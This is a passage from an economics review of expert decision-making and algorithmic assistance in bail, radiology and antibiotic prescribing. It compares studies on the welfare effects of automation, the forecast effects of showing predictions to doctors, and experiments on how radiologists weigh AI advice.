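Rambachan then simulated using an algorithm in place of the judges who made mistakes. Comparing the two requires deciding how bad for society it is to jail someone who would have come to court, relative to releasing someone who misses it. He varied this ratio, r. For a given r, the policymaker should jail people whose risk of missing court is above r/(1 + r).

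Replacing these judges in all their cases improved the results for most social weights. But when r was between 0.3 and 0.8, which corresponds to thresholds between 23 and 44 percent, the algorithm did no better than the judges, and sometimes did worse. Full automation could reduce worst-case welfare by up to 25 percent. In this range of r, the algorithm released about as many people as the judges did, which suggests that the judges' thresholds were already close to the policymaker's. The judges may also have had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

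Rambachan also tried replacing the judges only for the safest fifth and the riskiest fifth of defendants, where he had found the mistakes. This never reduced worst-case welfare, whatever the social weight, and could increase it by up to 20 percent. The gains and losses of 20 and 25 percent come from the 2022 version. The general conclusion is also in the journal abstract, where the wording is that replacing judges where they make mistakes "dominates the status quo". The earlier version had "weakly dominates".

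These results support partial automation more than full automation, but they don't guarantee a gain. Rambachan can only estimate a range for welfare, because we don't know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. He compares the lowest plausible welfare under the algorithm with the lowest under the judges. These two values may depend on different assumptions about the jailed defendants, so the algorithm could have the better worst case without improving welfare.

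The welfare calculation also counts only missed court dates and unnecessary detention. If some judges failed the test because they wanted to keep parents at home, the calculation would show an improvement from replacing those judges in the riskiest cases, even though doing so would send those parents to jail.

Replacing judges who passed the test could also reduce worst-case welfare. If a fifth of a court's judges failed, automating every decision might do worse than replacing only those judges.

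### Mistaken beliefs that look like payoffs

The test can't detect every mistaken belief. Suppose a judge wants to jail anyone whose risk of missing court is above 40 percent, but thinks everyone's odds of missing court are twice as high as they really are. Like the doctor who overestimated how common infections were, she looks like an accurate decision-maker with a lower threshold, here 25 percent, so she passes the test. Rambachan's exclusion restriction helps reveal errors that differ between groups, but not an error that affects all groups equally.

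People can also misjudge their own skill. In an appendix, Chan and colleagues consider a radiologist who thinks she is better or worse at reading X-rays than she really is. From her records, we can recover her actual skill, α, and the signal above which she diagnoses pneumonia. But she chose that cutoff based on the skill she thinks she has and the weight she gives to a missed case, b. Different combinations of the two can lead to the same cutoff, so we can't separate them using the records.

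A radiologist with an α of 0.76 and a b of 6.71 who believes that her α is 0.93 would set her cutoff at 1.31 instead of 1.19, by the formula given earlier. She would diagnose 95 of 1,000 patients instead of 118 and miss about 3 more cases. An analyst who assumes that she knows her own skill would estimate her b at 5.1 and conclude that she worries less about missed pneumonia than her colleagues do, when she worries just as much but overestimates how well she reads X-rays.

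Chan and colleagues estimated how skilled radiologists might think they are by assuming that everyone's b was 6.71 and calculating the skill that would explain each person's cutoff. These estimates mostly matched the radiologists' actual skill, especially among the more skilled, but the less skilled seemed to overestimate theirs.

This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it may seem, because the calculation attributes all differences in payoffs to beliefs. The calculation may also produce part of the pattern. The same cutoff can be right for two levels of skill, and in such cases Chan and colleagues chose the higher one. With a b of 6.71, for example, the formula gives nearly the same cutoff for an α of 0.65 and one of 0.80. A radiologist with an α of 0.65 who knew her skill exactly would therefore appear to think it was 0.80. This should affect only a minority of radiologists, since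 most have an α high enough to avoid the problem.

Chan and colleagues point out that a radiologist's cutoff causes the same loss of welfare whether it comes from unusual payoffs or from a mistaken belief. But the reason matters when a hospital tries to change the cutoff. Feedback about missed cases could help an overconfident radiologist, but would do little for one who knows how many cases she misses and considers the number acceptable. She would need different incentives or a rule to follow.

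Using incentives to offset a mistaken belief can also backfire. To make the overconfident radiologist use the right cutoff of 1.19, the hospital would have to raise her b from 6.71 to about 12.5, perhaps by penalizing missed cases. If she later learned her true skill and the penalty remained, she would diagnose about 180 patients per 1,000 instead of 118. The hospital would have done better to correct her belief first and then check whether she still needed an incentive.

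To choose a remedy, an analyst needs more than data on decisions and outcomes. She could ask decision-makers how likely they think the outcome is in each case, or how many cases they think they miss, and compare their answers with the records. She could also give feedback to a randomly chosen group of them and see whose decisions change.

### What the test can reject and what only a model can forecast

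The two approaches can reject different claims. Chan and colleagues' comparison of diagnosis and miss rates can reject the claim that radiologists are equally skilled. Their full model, with some choice of α and b, can match the error rates of almost any radiologist who does better than chance, so a good fit is not evidence that her beliefs are accurate. Rambachan's test can reject the claim that a single judge's beliefs are accurate without assuming a particular distribution of signals, but it doesn't show whether she is more skilled than another judge.

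The test also works for medical treatment. No outcomes are missing from the Danish laboratory results, so none need to be bounded. If a doctor's payoffs are the same for all patients, the infection rate in any untreated group can't be higher than in any treated group.

Doctor G, for example, never looks at the records. The infection rate is 36 percent both among the low-risk patients she treats and among the high-risk patients she leaves untreated, so she barely passes the test. The test can't rule out that she used the records and that her private information happened to lead to these decisions.

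A doctor who ignored the records and was only as good at examining patients as the average Danish doctor would fail the test. In Ribers and Ullrich's model, she treats 56 percent of infected patients and 26 percent of uninfected ones. The infection rate would then be lower among the patients she treats from a group with a 20 percent risk (35 percent) than among those she leaves untreated from a group with a 60 percent risk (47 percent). The test could support Ribers and Ullrich's conclusion that many doctors hardly use the records, without assuming normally distributed signals. It would still need an assumption about payoffs. If doctors wait for the laboratory result when a patient has recently taken antibiotics, recent antibiotic use belongs in x0.

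The test needs a lot of data because it relies on so few assumptions. The New York judges each heard at least 5,000 cases. Half of the radiologists in the X-ray study read about 500 or fewer, and the average Danish clinic had 211 consultations. Chan and colleagues could estimate skill with fewer cases per person by making assumptions about how skill and payoffs vary across the group. An analyst could instead apply Rambachan's test to pooled decisions, but a group of accurate doctors could then fail because their thresholds differ.

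The test also does not describe how people's decisions would change with better information, which makes it difficult to forecast the effect of giving them that information. Rambachan could estimate the effect of replacing judges with an algorithm because the judges' beliefs no longer matter once the algorithm decides. If the court only shows judges the predictions, the effect depends on what they already know and how they combine it with the new information. Chan and colleagues could simulate better training or a second reader for each X-ray because their model describes how a radiologist's decisions would change with better information.

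Doctors F and G both pass the test, but a machine prediction would help only Doctor G. To forecast that difference, the analyst has to make assumptions about the information the doctors use to make decisions.

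## Simulating predictions, incentives and imposed rules

A health authority that wants better antibiotic prescribing can show doctors machine predictions, give them an incentive to prescribe less, or make them follow a rule. Ribers and Ullrich used their 2023 estimates for 175 Danish clinics to forecast what each policy would do. In a similar 2020 forecast, based on largely the same data, they had reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of showing doctors predictions.

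### From estimates to a forecast

Each clinic in the model has three parameters: the type noise r, the clinical noise q and the action threshold c. To simulate a policy, the analyst changes the parameter that the policy would affect and holds the others fixed. She then recalculates each patient's chance of getting an antibiotic, given the patient's type and laboratory result, and adds up these chances. Because every patient has a laboratory result, she can count treated infections and needless prescriptions separately.

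Setting r to zero simulates showing the doctor predictions, because she then knows every patient's type exactly. A doctor who used to ignore the records would then treat many more high-risk patients and many fewer low-risk ones. This assumes she believes the prediction and combines it perfectly with her own examination, but about a third of the doctors in Huang and colleagues' experiment practically ignored an AI prediction.

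An incentive raises c by the same amount in every clinic. Ribers and Ullrich have in mind a tax on antibiotics or a nudge, but a ministry can't use the model to work out what size of tax would raise c by, say, 0.02.

Simulating the imposed rule does not require a model of the doctor. Ribers and Ullrich gave the algorithm the doctor's own decision as an extra predictor, then simulated prescribing an antibiotic to every patient whose predicted risk was above 51 percent. They chose that cutoff to reduce prescribing as much as possible without treating fewer infected patients. Under this rule, the doctor's decision determines treatment only in doubtful cases. When the records suggest a very low or very high risk, the prediction stays on the same side of 51 percent whatever she decides.

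### Four policies

In the 36,972 consultations, doctors wrote 14,359 prescriptions before the laboratory result arrived, 8,704 for infected patients and 5,655 for uninfected ones. The table shows how each policy would change these numbers.

| Policy | Change in the model | All prescriptions | Treated infections | Needless prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed rule | None | −8.9% | 0 | −22.7% |
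| Predictions shown | r = 0 | +3.5% | +8.3% | −3.9% |
| Predictions and incentives | r = 0, c rises by 0.038 | −8.1% | 0 | −20.6% |
| Incentives alone | c rises by 0.021 | −8.1% | −5.7% | −11.8% |

Showing predictions increases prescribing for the same reason it did for Doctor A. The average patient's 38 percent chance of infection is below the average threshold of 43 percent, so better information mostly reveals infections that doctors would have left untreated. Doctors would treat about 720 more infected patients and write about 220 fewer needless prescriptions.

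Incentives alone reduce both needed and needless prescriptions because they don't help doctors tell infected patients from uninfected ones. Doctors stop treating the patients who were just above their thresholds for prescribing, and about 43 percent of those patients have an infection. This avoids about 670 needless prescriptions but leaves about 500 more infected patients waiting for treatment.

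Ribers and Ullrich chose the increase of 0.038 so that, with both policies in place, the two effects on infected patients cancel out and only the fall in needless prescriptions remains.

These figures, including the forecast 3.5 percent increase, cover only prescriptions written before the result. Infected patients who wait may still get an antibiotic once the result arrives. Ribers and Ullrich cite research in which symptoms persisted in 76 percent of untreated patients. If the same share of infected patients who wait got an antibiotic later, treating 720 more of them immediately would avoid about 550 later prescriptions. That would offset the increase of about 500, and total antibiotic use would hardly change. Under incentives alone, the fall in total use would shrink from about 1,160 prescriptions to about 790.

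### What the imposed rule owes to its threshold

In the simulations, the imposed rule reduces prescriptions by 8.9 percent without leaving more infections untreated, but when doctors see the predictions and decide for themselves, they prescribe more before the test result arrives. An analyst who simulated only the imposed rule might credit the algorithm with the whole improvement and wrongly expect much of it to appear once doctors saw the predictions.

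The rule treats patients whose risk is above 51 percent, while the average doctor prescribes above 43 percent. The rule therefore imposes different payoffs as well as adding information. In the simulation that combines predictions with incentives, doctors get the predictions and also raise their thresholds by 0.038. The higher thresholds remove about 1,670 prescriptions and turn the 3.5 percent increase in prescribing into an 8.1 percent decrease, close to the result of the imposed rule.

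The predictions still contribute a lot. Incentives alone achieve the same 8.1 percent reduction, but leave about 500 more infected patients untreated at first. The predictions identify enough additional infections to make up for those that higher thresholds would miss.

The imposed rule also affects clinics unevenly. Some would prescribe much more than they do now, and others would leave many more infections untreated. Ribers and Ullrich calculated how each clinic would fare by its own estimated payoffs, on a scale where 0 is present practice and 1 is perfect decisions. The average gain is 0.074 under the imposed rule, 0.119 with predictions, 0.114 with predictions and incentives, and −0.001 with incentives alone. A sizable share of clinics would be worse off under the imposed rule, so their doctors would have a reason to resist it. Every clinic gains from seeing predictions, but this reflects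 the model's assumption that doctors combine information perfectly, which means that more information can't make them worse off on average.

Ribers and Ullrich's companion study describes a rule that might be easier to apply. Patients with a low predicted risk wait for the test result, those with a high predicted risk get an antibiotic at once, and doctors decide about the rest. If doctors complied, prescribing would fall by 8.1 percent and needless prescribing by 20.3 percent, with no fewer infections treated. The algorithm would decide 47.2 percent of cases. Rules that left no decisions to doctors did not improve on present practice. If the rule also had to avoid shifting prescriptions between social groups, total prescribing would fall by 6.1 to 8.1 percent, depending on the groups.

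### Scoring the policies

To rank the policies, the analyst needs a social weight. Let c* be the harm that the health authority attaches to one prescription, if the harm of leaving one infection untreated until the result arrives is 1. The payoff from a set of decisions is then

payoff = −(untreated infections) − c* × (prescriptions).

Ribers and Ullrich's welfare index compares the gain from a policy with the gain from perfect decisions:

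W = (payoff under the policy − present payoff) / (payoff from perfect decisions − present payoff).

W is 0 if nothing improves and 1 if every infected patient gets an antibiotic and nobody else does. The numerator is the number of additional treated infections, minus c* times the number of additional prescriptions. The next table shows this net gain for three values of c*, calculated from the forecasts and rounded to the nearest ten.

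| Net gain, in untreated infections | c* = 0.30 | c* = 0.43 | c* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed rule | 380 | 550 | 770 |
| Predictions shown | 570 | 510 | 420 |
| Predictions and incentives | 350 | 500 | 700 |
| Incentives alone | −150 | 0 | 200 |

At a c* of 0.43, perfect decisions would gain about 5,500, so showing predictions has a W of about 0.09. An authority should show predictions and leave the decision to doctors if it worries less about resistance than the average doctor does, and should add incentives or impose the rule if it worries more. Incentives alone are never the best policy, because combining them with predictions removes as many prescriptions and leaves fewer infections untreated.

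When the authority chooses c*, it should count only the harm that waiting prevents, because waiting often just postpones a prescription. If 24 percent of infections clear up on their own and the other patients get an antibiotic later, a threshold of 0.43 corresponds to a harm of about 0.64 for each course of antibiotics. Ribers and Ullrich show that their forecasts are the same under both interpretations of the threshold. But an authority that set c* at 0.64 because it considers each course that harmful would overstate the value of delaying treatment.

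### The opposite forecast in 2020

In the 2020 version, Ribers and Ullrich forecast that showing doctors the predictions would reduce prescribing by 25.4 percent, which was the main result in the abstract. Doctors would need no incentive to prescribe less, and they would treat fewer infected patients as well as fewer uninfected ones.

| | 2020 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 194 | 175 |
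| Consultations | 42,480 | 36,972 |
| Clinical signal | Tracks a continuous index of illness | Tracks whether the patient has an infection |
| Doctor's knowledge of her usual patients | None | Average and spread of types in her clinic |
| Machine predictions | Assumed unbiased | Recalibrated for each clinic |
| Average c | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Predictions shown: all prescriptions | −25.4% | +3.5% |
| Predictions shown: treated infections | −13.1% | +8.3% |
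| Predictions shown: needless prescriptions | −44.5% | −3.9% |
| Imposed rule: all prescriptions | −10.0% | −8.9% |

The advice to a health authority changed too. In the 2020 version, showing predictions was the best policy for an authority that disliked prescribing at least as much as the average doctor did, but in the 2023 version it is best only for an authority that dislikes prescribing less than the average doctor does. Based on the 2020 version, an authority with a c* of 0.60 would have bought the tool and expected a large fall in antibiotic use. Based on the 2023 version, it should not rely on the tool alone.

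The 2023 version doesn't mention the earlier forecast or explain why it changed. The last row of the table suggests that the sample is not the main reason. The imposed rule, which requires no estimates of skill or payoffs, has almost the same effect on prescribing as before. The forecast that depends on the model of the doctor changed much more.

### Why the sign changed

The most likely explanation is that the models differ in what the doctor knows before she sees a patient. In the 2023 model, she knows how common infections are in her clinic and treats her impressions of a patient with suitable caution. In the 2020 model, she does not know this and takes her impressions at face value, as if infection and no infection were equally likely beforehand.

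Suppose a doctor assumes even odds of infection before she examines a patient, and treats when she thinks the chance of infection is above 56 percent. The evidence at her cutoff then has a likelihood ratio of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. But if 38 percent of her patients have an infection, the true odds before the examination are 0.61, and the same evidence raises them only to 0.78. Patients at her cutoff therefore have a 44 percent chance of infection. A doctor who knows the infection rate and treats above 44 percent would treat the same patients. That cutoff is very close to the average c in the 2023 version.

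As in the earlier example of Doctor A's mistaken beliefs, the two doctors make the same decisions today but respond differently to an accurate prediction of each patient's risk. The doctor who started from even odds keeps her high threshold, and far fewer patients now reach it.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. With the average 2020 estimates and the average clinic's mix of patients, the 2020 model implies that a doctor prescribes to 39 percent of patients, as real doctors did. If she then learns each patient's type from the prediction, she prescribes to 24 percent. If she instead knows her clinic's usual patients from the start and her threshold for prescribing is just under 43 percent, with the clinical signal as it was in 2020, she prescribes to 39 percent without the prediction and 40 percent with it. Changing what she knows about her usual patients, and the threshold that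 fits her decisions, is therefore enough to turn the forecast fall in prescribing into a slight rise. The calculation uses one average doctor, so it can't show how much the other revisions contributed across all the clinics.

The 2023 assumption is more plausible because Danish doctors get regular feedback from the laboratory. But the 2023 model goes further and assumes that each doctor knows the mix in her own clinic exactly. A doctor who somewhat overestimates how common infections are would fall between the two versions, and predictions might reduce her prescribing.

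The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in prescribing was −26.1 to −23.1 percent in 2020 and is 3.1 to 4.0 percent in 2023. Both intervals are narrow and exclude zero, even though the forecasts have opposite signs. Such intervals measure how much a forecast could vary by chance if the model is right, not how much it would change under another reasonable model. The sign of a forecast from a single specification is therefore not a sound basis for policy, however narrow the interval.

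### Fit to decisions the model has not seen

Both versions report that simulated prescribing closely matches doctors' actual prescribing. This is weak evidence, because Ribers and Ullrich made the comparison on the same consultations they had used to estimate the model, and because two models with opposite forecasts both matched closely.

A stricter test would be to estimate each doctor's skill and payoffs from the 2011 consultations and use them to predict that doctor's decisions in 2012, separately for infected and uninfected patients at each level of risk. The machine predictions should also be recalibrated with earlier data only. Ribers and Ullrich recalibrated them using the results of the same patients whose treatment they simulated, which a doctor using the tool could not do.

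The analyst should also simulate present practice. Ribers and Ullrich subtract doctors' actual decisions from the simulated ones, so any error in reproducing present practice becomes part of the forecast. If the model overstated present prescribing by 2 percent, that error would account for more than half of the 3.5 percent increase (about 500 prescriptions). Comparing the simulated policy with simulated present practice would largely avoid this problem.

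As long as conditions stay the same, even a perfect match in new data could not show whether a doctor starts from even odds or knows her clinic's infection rate. But if infections became rarer, only the doctor who knows the rate would require stronger evidence before prescribing. An analyst could look for this difference when a clinic's mix of patients changes, and could also ask doctors how many of the patients they test turn out to have an infection.

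### Other signals and other samples

In the 2023 version, Ribers and Ullrich checked robustness by repeating the simulations, first for patients with no antibiotics or tests in the previous 12 weeks and then for the 68 clinics with at least 200 consultations. Showing doctors the predictions increased simulated prescribing by 4.1 percent in the first check and 3.3 percent in the second. The fall in needless prescriptions was less stable, at only 0.2 percent in the first check. Neither check would have exposed the problem with the 2020 forecast, because both changed the sample but kept the same model of the doctor.

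More useful checks would change what the doctor knows and how she learns it. The analyst could let the clinical signal track severity, let its errors depend on the doctor's impression of the records, or let the doctor misjudge how common infections are. If prescribing rises in some of these versions and falls in others, the direction of the change is unknown.

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) offers a more systematic way to vary assumptions about the distribution of something the analyst can't observe, such as a doctor's signal. The method finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all distributions within a chosen distance of the one she assumed. It would show how much a forecast depends on the assumption that signals are normally distributed. It keeps the rest of the model fixed, so the analyst would still have to check separately what happens if doctors don't know their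 clinic's infection rate.

### Bounds for any information

An analyst can go further and assume nothing about the form of the doctor's information. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, show how to find every outcome that remains possible when a person's payoffs change but her information does not. The analyst imagines that the doctor made two decisions about each patient at the same moment, one with her present payoffs and one with the new payoffs. The analyst then considers every possible joint distribution of the two decisions and the patient's infection status, subject to two conditions:

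- The present decisions and infections occur together as often as they do in the data.
- For each combination of the two decisions, the doctor could not do better on average by changing either one.

Both conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities, so linear programming can find the highest and lowest possible values of any outcome, such as the number of prescriptions.

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the method with a worker who decides whether to take a job that is equally likely to be good or bad for him. He decides correctly three quarters of the time. The data on his past decisions fit two cases. In the first, he knows the answer for certain half the time and tosses a coin otherwise. In the second, he always has a hint that is right three times out of four. If the job became slightly more attractive, he would take it instead of tossing a coin in the first case, but would still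 follow his hint in the second.

The same problem affects forecasts about incentives. Doctor A treats 390 of 1,000 patients, of whom 240 have an infection. Suppose an incentive raises her threshold from 0.43 to 0.45. At one extreme, all the patients she treats look alike to her, with a 0.62 chance of infection, and she continues to treat all 390. At the other, she is certain that 127 of them have an infection and thinks the other 263 each have a chance of exactly 0.43, so she treats only the 127. She could therefore write anywhere from 127 to 390 prescriptions. Her payoff is much more predictable, because even dropping all 263 prescriptions gains her only 263 × 0.02 under the new threshold, which is equivalent to avoiding about 5 untreated infections.

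This example took her threshold as given, but without the assumption of normal signals, the data only narrow it to a range. Of the patients she treats, 62 percent have an infection, compared with 26 percent of those she doesn't treat. Her decisions are therefore consistent with any threshold between 0.26 and 0.62, whereas assuming normal signals gave exactly 0.45. The analyst has to calculate the bounds for each threshold that seems possible.

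Bergemann and colleagues also extend the method to people who get new information. The analyst can assume that the doctor sees the prediction and still knows everything she knew before. The analyst can't rule out that the doctor learns more than that, so the upper bound allows for perfect decisions. The lower bound is more useful, because it is the gain to a doctor who knows only the prediction and what her own earlier decision reveals.

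For Doctor G, who never looked at the records, this guaranteed gain is close to zero. The infection rate among the low-risk patients she treats is 36 percent, just below her threshold of 37 percent, so no longer treating them would bring a benefit equal to avoiding about 2 untreated infections per 1,000 patients. The forecast based on normal signals was 18 more treated infections and 39 fewer needless prescriptions, a net gain of about 26. Most of the forecast gain therefore comes from assumptions about how strongly she suspected an infection in each patient, which her yes-or-no decisions don't record.

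Even these bounds assume that the doctor's beliefs are accurate given what she knows, so they don't cover a doctor who starts from a 50 percent chance of infection when 38 percent of her patients have one, or one who gives a prediction too little weight.

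## Checking the forecast against how people use predictions

When Ribers and Ullrich simulate showing doctors a prediction, they assume that each doctor believes it and combines it perfectly with what she already knows. Testing this assumption requires giving people predictions and seeing what they do. A tool can change a doctor's decision by changing her beliefs or by changing how much she minds each kind of error, and researchers can't tell which from her decisions alone. In the most informative experiments, they therefore ask participants for a probability as well as a decision.

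### Radiologists with and without AI

Agarwal and colleagues did this with 227 professional radiologists. The figures here come from the August 2026 version of their study. One part of the experiment ran from January to May 2022, according to its registry entry (Agarwal 2023, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*). The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several abnormalities.

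The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also got the AI's probabilities, the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. For each possible abnormality, they used a slider to estimate the probability that the patient had it. Unless they had definitely ruled it out, they also chose whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

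Agarwal and colleagues combined three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Repeat readings show how seeing the prediction changes one person's probability for one patient. But that person may remember the patient or the AI's earlier answer. In the Vietnamese group, predictions from an earlier session had no visible effect on later answers, so the two-week gap between sessions seems to have been long enough.

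Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital. The panel assessed every patient, and the researchers counted an abnormality as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50 percent.

The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest. The table shows how far the radiologists' probabilities were from the AI's and from the panel's yes-or-no answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors in brackets.

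| | Distance from the AI | Distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average with the X-ray alone | 0.212 | 0.226 |
| Change with AI predictions | −0.040 (0.003) | +0.003 (0.004) |
| Change with patient history | −0.001 (0.002) | −0.009 (0.004) |

The radiologists moved their probabilities almost a fifth of the way towards the AI's, but they became no more accurate and took about 4 percent longer. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

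This is surprising because the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, and a person who combined its predictions perfectly with an average radiologist's judgment would have reached 0.88. The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. Seeing a prediction, whatever its value, can't make a person who combines information perfectly worse on average, so these results contradict the assumption behind the antibiotic simulations.

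The panel is a weak point in the experiment because the results depend on the standard used. If the standard is the average view of the other participants who had the history, the AI beats only 43 percent of radiologists. The estimated effect of the AI also ranges from a slight improvement of 0.006 to a deterioration of 0.019. The improvement appears when the panel's average probability replaces its yes-or-no answer, and the deterioration when the standard is the view of participants who saw only the X-ray. No version shows a gain close to what perfect use of the prediction would bring.

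### Two mistakes in weighing the AI

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

log(final odds) = *a* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + *h* × log(odds from her own reading).

A person who updates perfectly has *a* and *h* both equal to 1 and uses the correct likelihood ratio given what she already knows. (Agarwal and colleagues write *b* and *d* for these weights.) In the best-fitting model, *a* is 0.26 and *h* is 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent, and the AI provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. Her estimate should rise to 60 percent, but with these weights it rises only to 32 percent.

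If a radiologist gives the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, she wastes part of its value, but her decisions don't get worse as long as she gives her own information its full weight. The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading although both come from the same image. Suppose 15 percent of patients have an abnormality. The AI gives one patient a probability of 30 percent, which on its own is evidence for the abnormality. But the radiologist has already seen something suspicious and put the chance at 50 percent. If the abnormality were there, the AI would probably have given a higher figure, so its 30 percent should make her less confident. If she treats it as independent evidence, she becomes more confident.

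Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments. In those cases, the AI increased their average error by 0.042. In the 25.1 percent where their model predicts a benefit, the AI reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, where their model makes no clear prediction, the error rose by 0.032. The three effects almost cancel out, which explains why accuracy did not improve on average. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyzes the same mistake theoretically and calls it correlation neglect. The Danish doctors in Huang and colleagues' experiment also made this mistake.

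The evidence that radiologists give the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment is less secure, because it depends on taking their stated probabilities at face value. When Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the radiologists' own reports to match how often the panel found the abnormality, the two weights were close, at 0.60 and 0.64. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect, in an experiment where the AI gave recommendations instead of probabilities.

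Underweighting a prediction can eliminate a forecast rise in prescribing. Doctor A went from 390 to 403 prescriptions per 1,000 patients when she used an independent prediction perfectly. If she gave the prediction a weight of 0.26 and her own information its full weight, she would write 389, treating 14 more infected patients and 15 fewer uninfected ones than without the prediction.

### What stated probabilities reveal and what they cost

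An analyst who has a person's stated probability and decision for each case can separate skill from payoffs without assuming normally distributed signals. The probabilities show how well she distinguishes patients who have a condition from those who don't, and comparing them with her decisions shows her action threshold. Agarwal and colleagues estimated this threshold for each radiologist as the stated probability at which she was equally likely to recommend follow-up or not. For the two main findings, the median threshold was 33 percent, which corresponds to considering a false alarm about half as bad as a miss. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 21 to 56 percent.

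Stated probabilities can also distinguish doctors who make identical decisions, such as Doctor A and the doctor who overestimated how common infections were. The laboratory results would show that the second doctor's probabilities were too high.

But the estimated thresholds will be inaccurate if the reported probabilities are. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up whenever the true chance is above 13 percent, but sets the slider to 30 percent when the chance is 13 percent. Her estimated threshold would be 30 percent. Inaccurate reporting may be one reason these thresholds are higher and more varied than those of Chan and colleagues, though the abnormalities and the decision were also different. Inaccurate reporting affects her measured skill less, because the area under the curve depends only on how she ranks patients.

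The recommendations also had no consequences for patients. A radiologist who fears being sued for missing something at work may not have that fear in an experiment, so her payoffs may differ even if she reads the X-rays just as carefully. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays, which suggests that their skill and effort were similar but doesn't show whether their payoffs were.

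Asking for probabilities also takes a lot of money and time. The companies that supplied most of the radiologists received $7.50 to $13 per patient, and each radiologist in the Vietnamese group had to read 240 X-rays over four sessions. To encourage honest answers, Agarwal and colleagues offered some participants a chance to win a $120 bonus. Their chance of winning rose as their average squared error fell. Under this rule, people do best by reporting what they believe. The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy.

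### Who benefits from a prediction

A hospital might want to give the tool only to the people it helps. In the models, less skilled people usually gain more. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this outside medicine in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They asked 732 people to estimate the chance that each of 160 people in photographs was over 21. Some participants got help from an AI that they knew was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best person.

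People with lower ability gained more. Among people of equal ability, those who judged their own accuracy realistically gained more than those who were over- or underconfident. The journal version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, estimates that if everyone judged their own ability correctly, the AI would reduce inequality in performance by nearly twice as much as it does.

The evidence from radiologists is weaker. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) discusses a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study of 140 radiologists from the CheXpert experiment. In that study, Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' performance without AI didn't consistently predict how much they would gain from using it.

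Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill and their improvement with AI on different patients. Using the same X-rays for both would have wrongly suggested that less skilled radiologists benefit more, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some X-rays without AI will usually do better on the same ones next time, even if the AI is useless.

Martin, also a co-author of the photograph experiment, took the same precaution and studied all 227 radiologists. He looked at 15 types of abnormality and counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 50 percent as the panel's. This treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Accuracy rose from 90.1 percent without AI to 90.6 percent with it.

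When he considered only accuracy without AI, less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more, but the relationship was just short of statistical significance. It became clearer when he also took into account how realistic each radiologist's confidence was:

- A radiologist who was one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from the AI.
- A radiologist whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to her accuracy gained 0.49 points more.

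These differences are sizable compared with an average gain of half a point, but they are correlations. The correlation for confidence was not significant with another common measure of calibration, and neither correlation was significant in a group of 140 radiologists that Martin assembled to resemble the earlier study's group. A hospital should therefore be cautious about using a test of skill or confidence to decide who gets the tool.

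An overconfident person may also ignore a prediction that she considers good. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to check facts with and without AI predictions. The participants responded too little to the AI, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, not because they doubted the AI. Telling such users how accurate the AI is may therefore help less than showing them how often they are wrong.

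### Dividing the cases

If people combine information badly, it may be better to give each case either to the AI or to a person. In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the other cases along with its predictions. But showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. Participants also put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, an effect that the antibiotic simulations leave out.

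Agarwal and colleagues calculated a similar division of cases between the AI and the radiologists, who cost about $10 per patient. The best policy depends on the harm from a missed abnormality, measured in dollars. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if the harm is below about $100. As the harm increases, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51 percent, mostly without seeing the prediction. If they combined the prediction with their own information perfectly, it would be best to show it to them in many more cases.

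These divisions depend on the AI. CheXpert dates from 2019 and doesn't use the patient's history, which proved valuable in the experiment. A newer algorithm that is more accurate and uses the history might leave fewer cases where a radiologist does better. The policy also depends on payoffs, because the calculation uses the radiologists' own estimated trade-off between misses and false alarms.

People assisted by an AI can do better than either would alone if the advice is designed around how people use it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, an algorithm, and people assisted by the algorithm, in which the assisted people did best in only 16. McLaughlin and Spiess then ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with one of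 several recommendation algorithms. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Those who used it outperformed both unassisted participants and the best algorithm on its own.

### When advice changes payoffs

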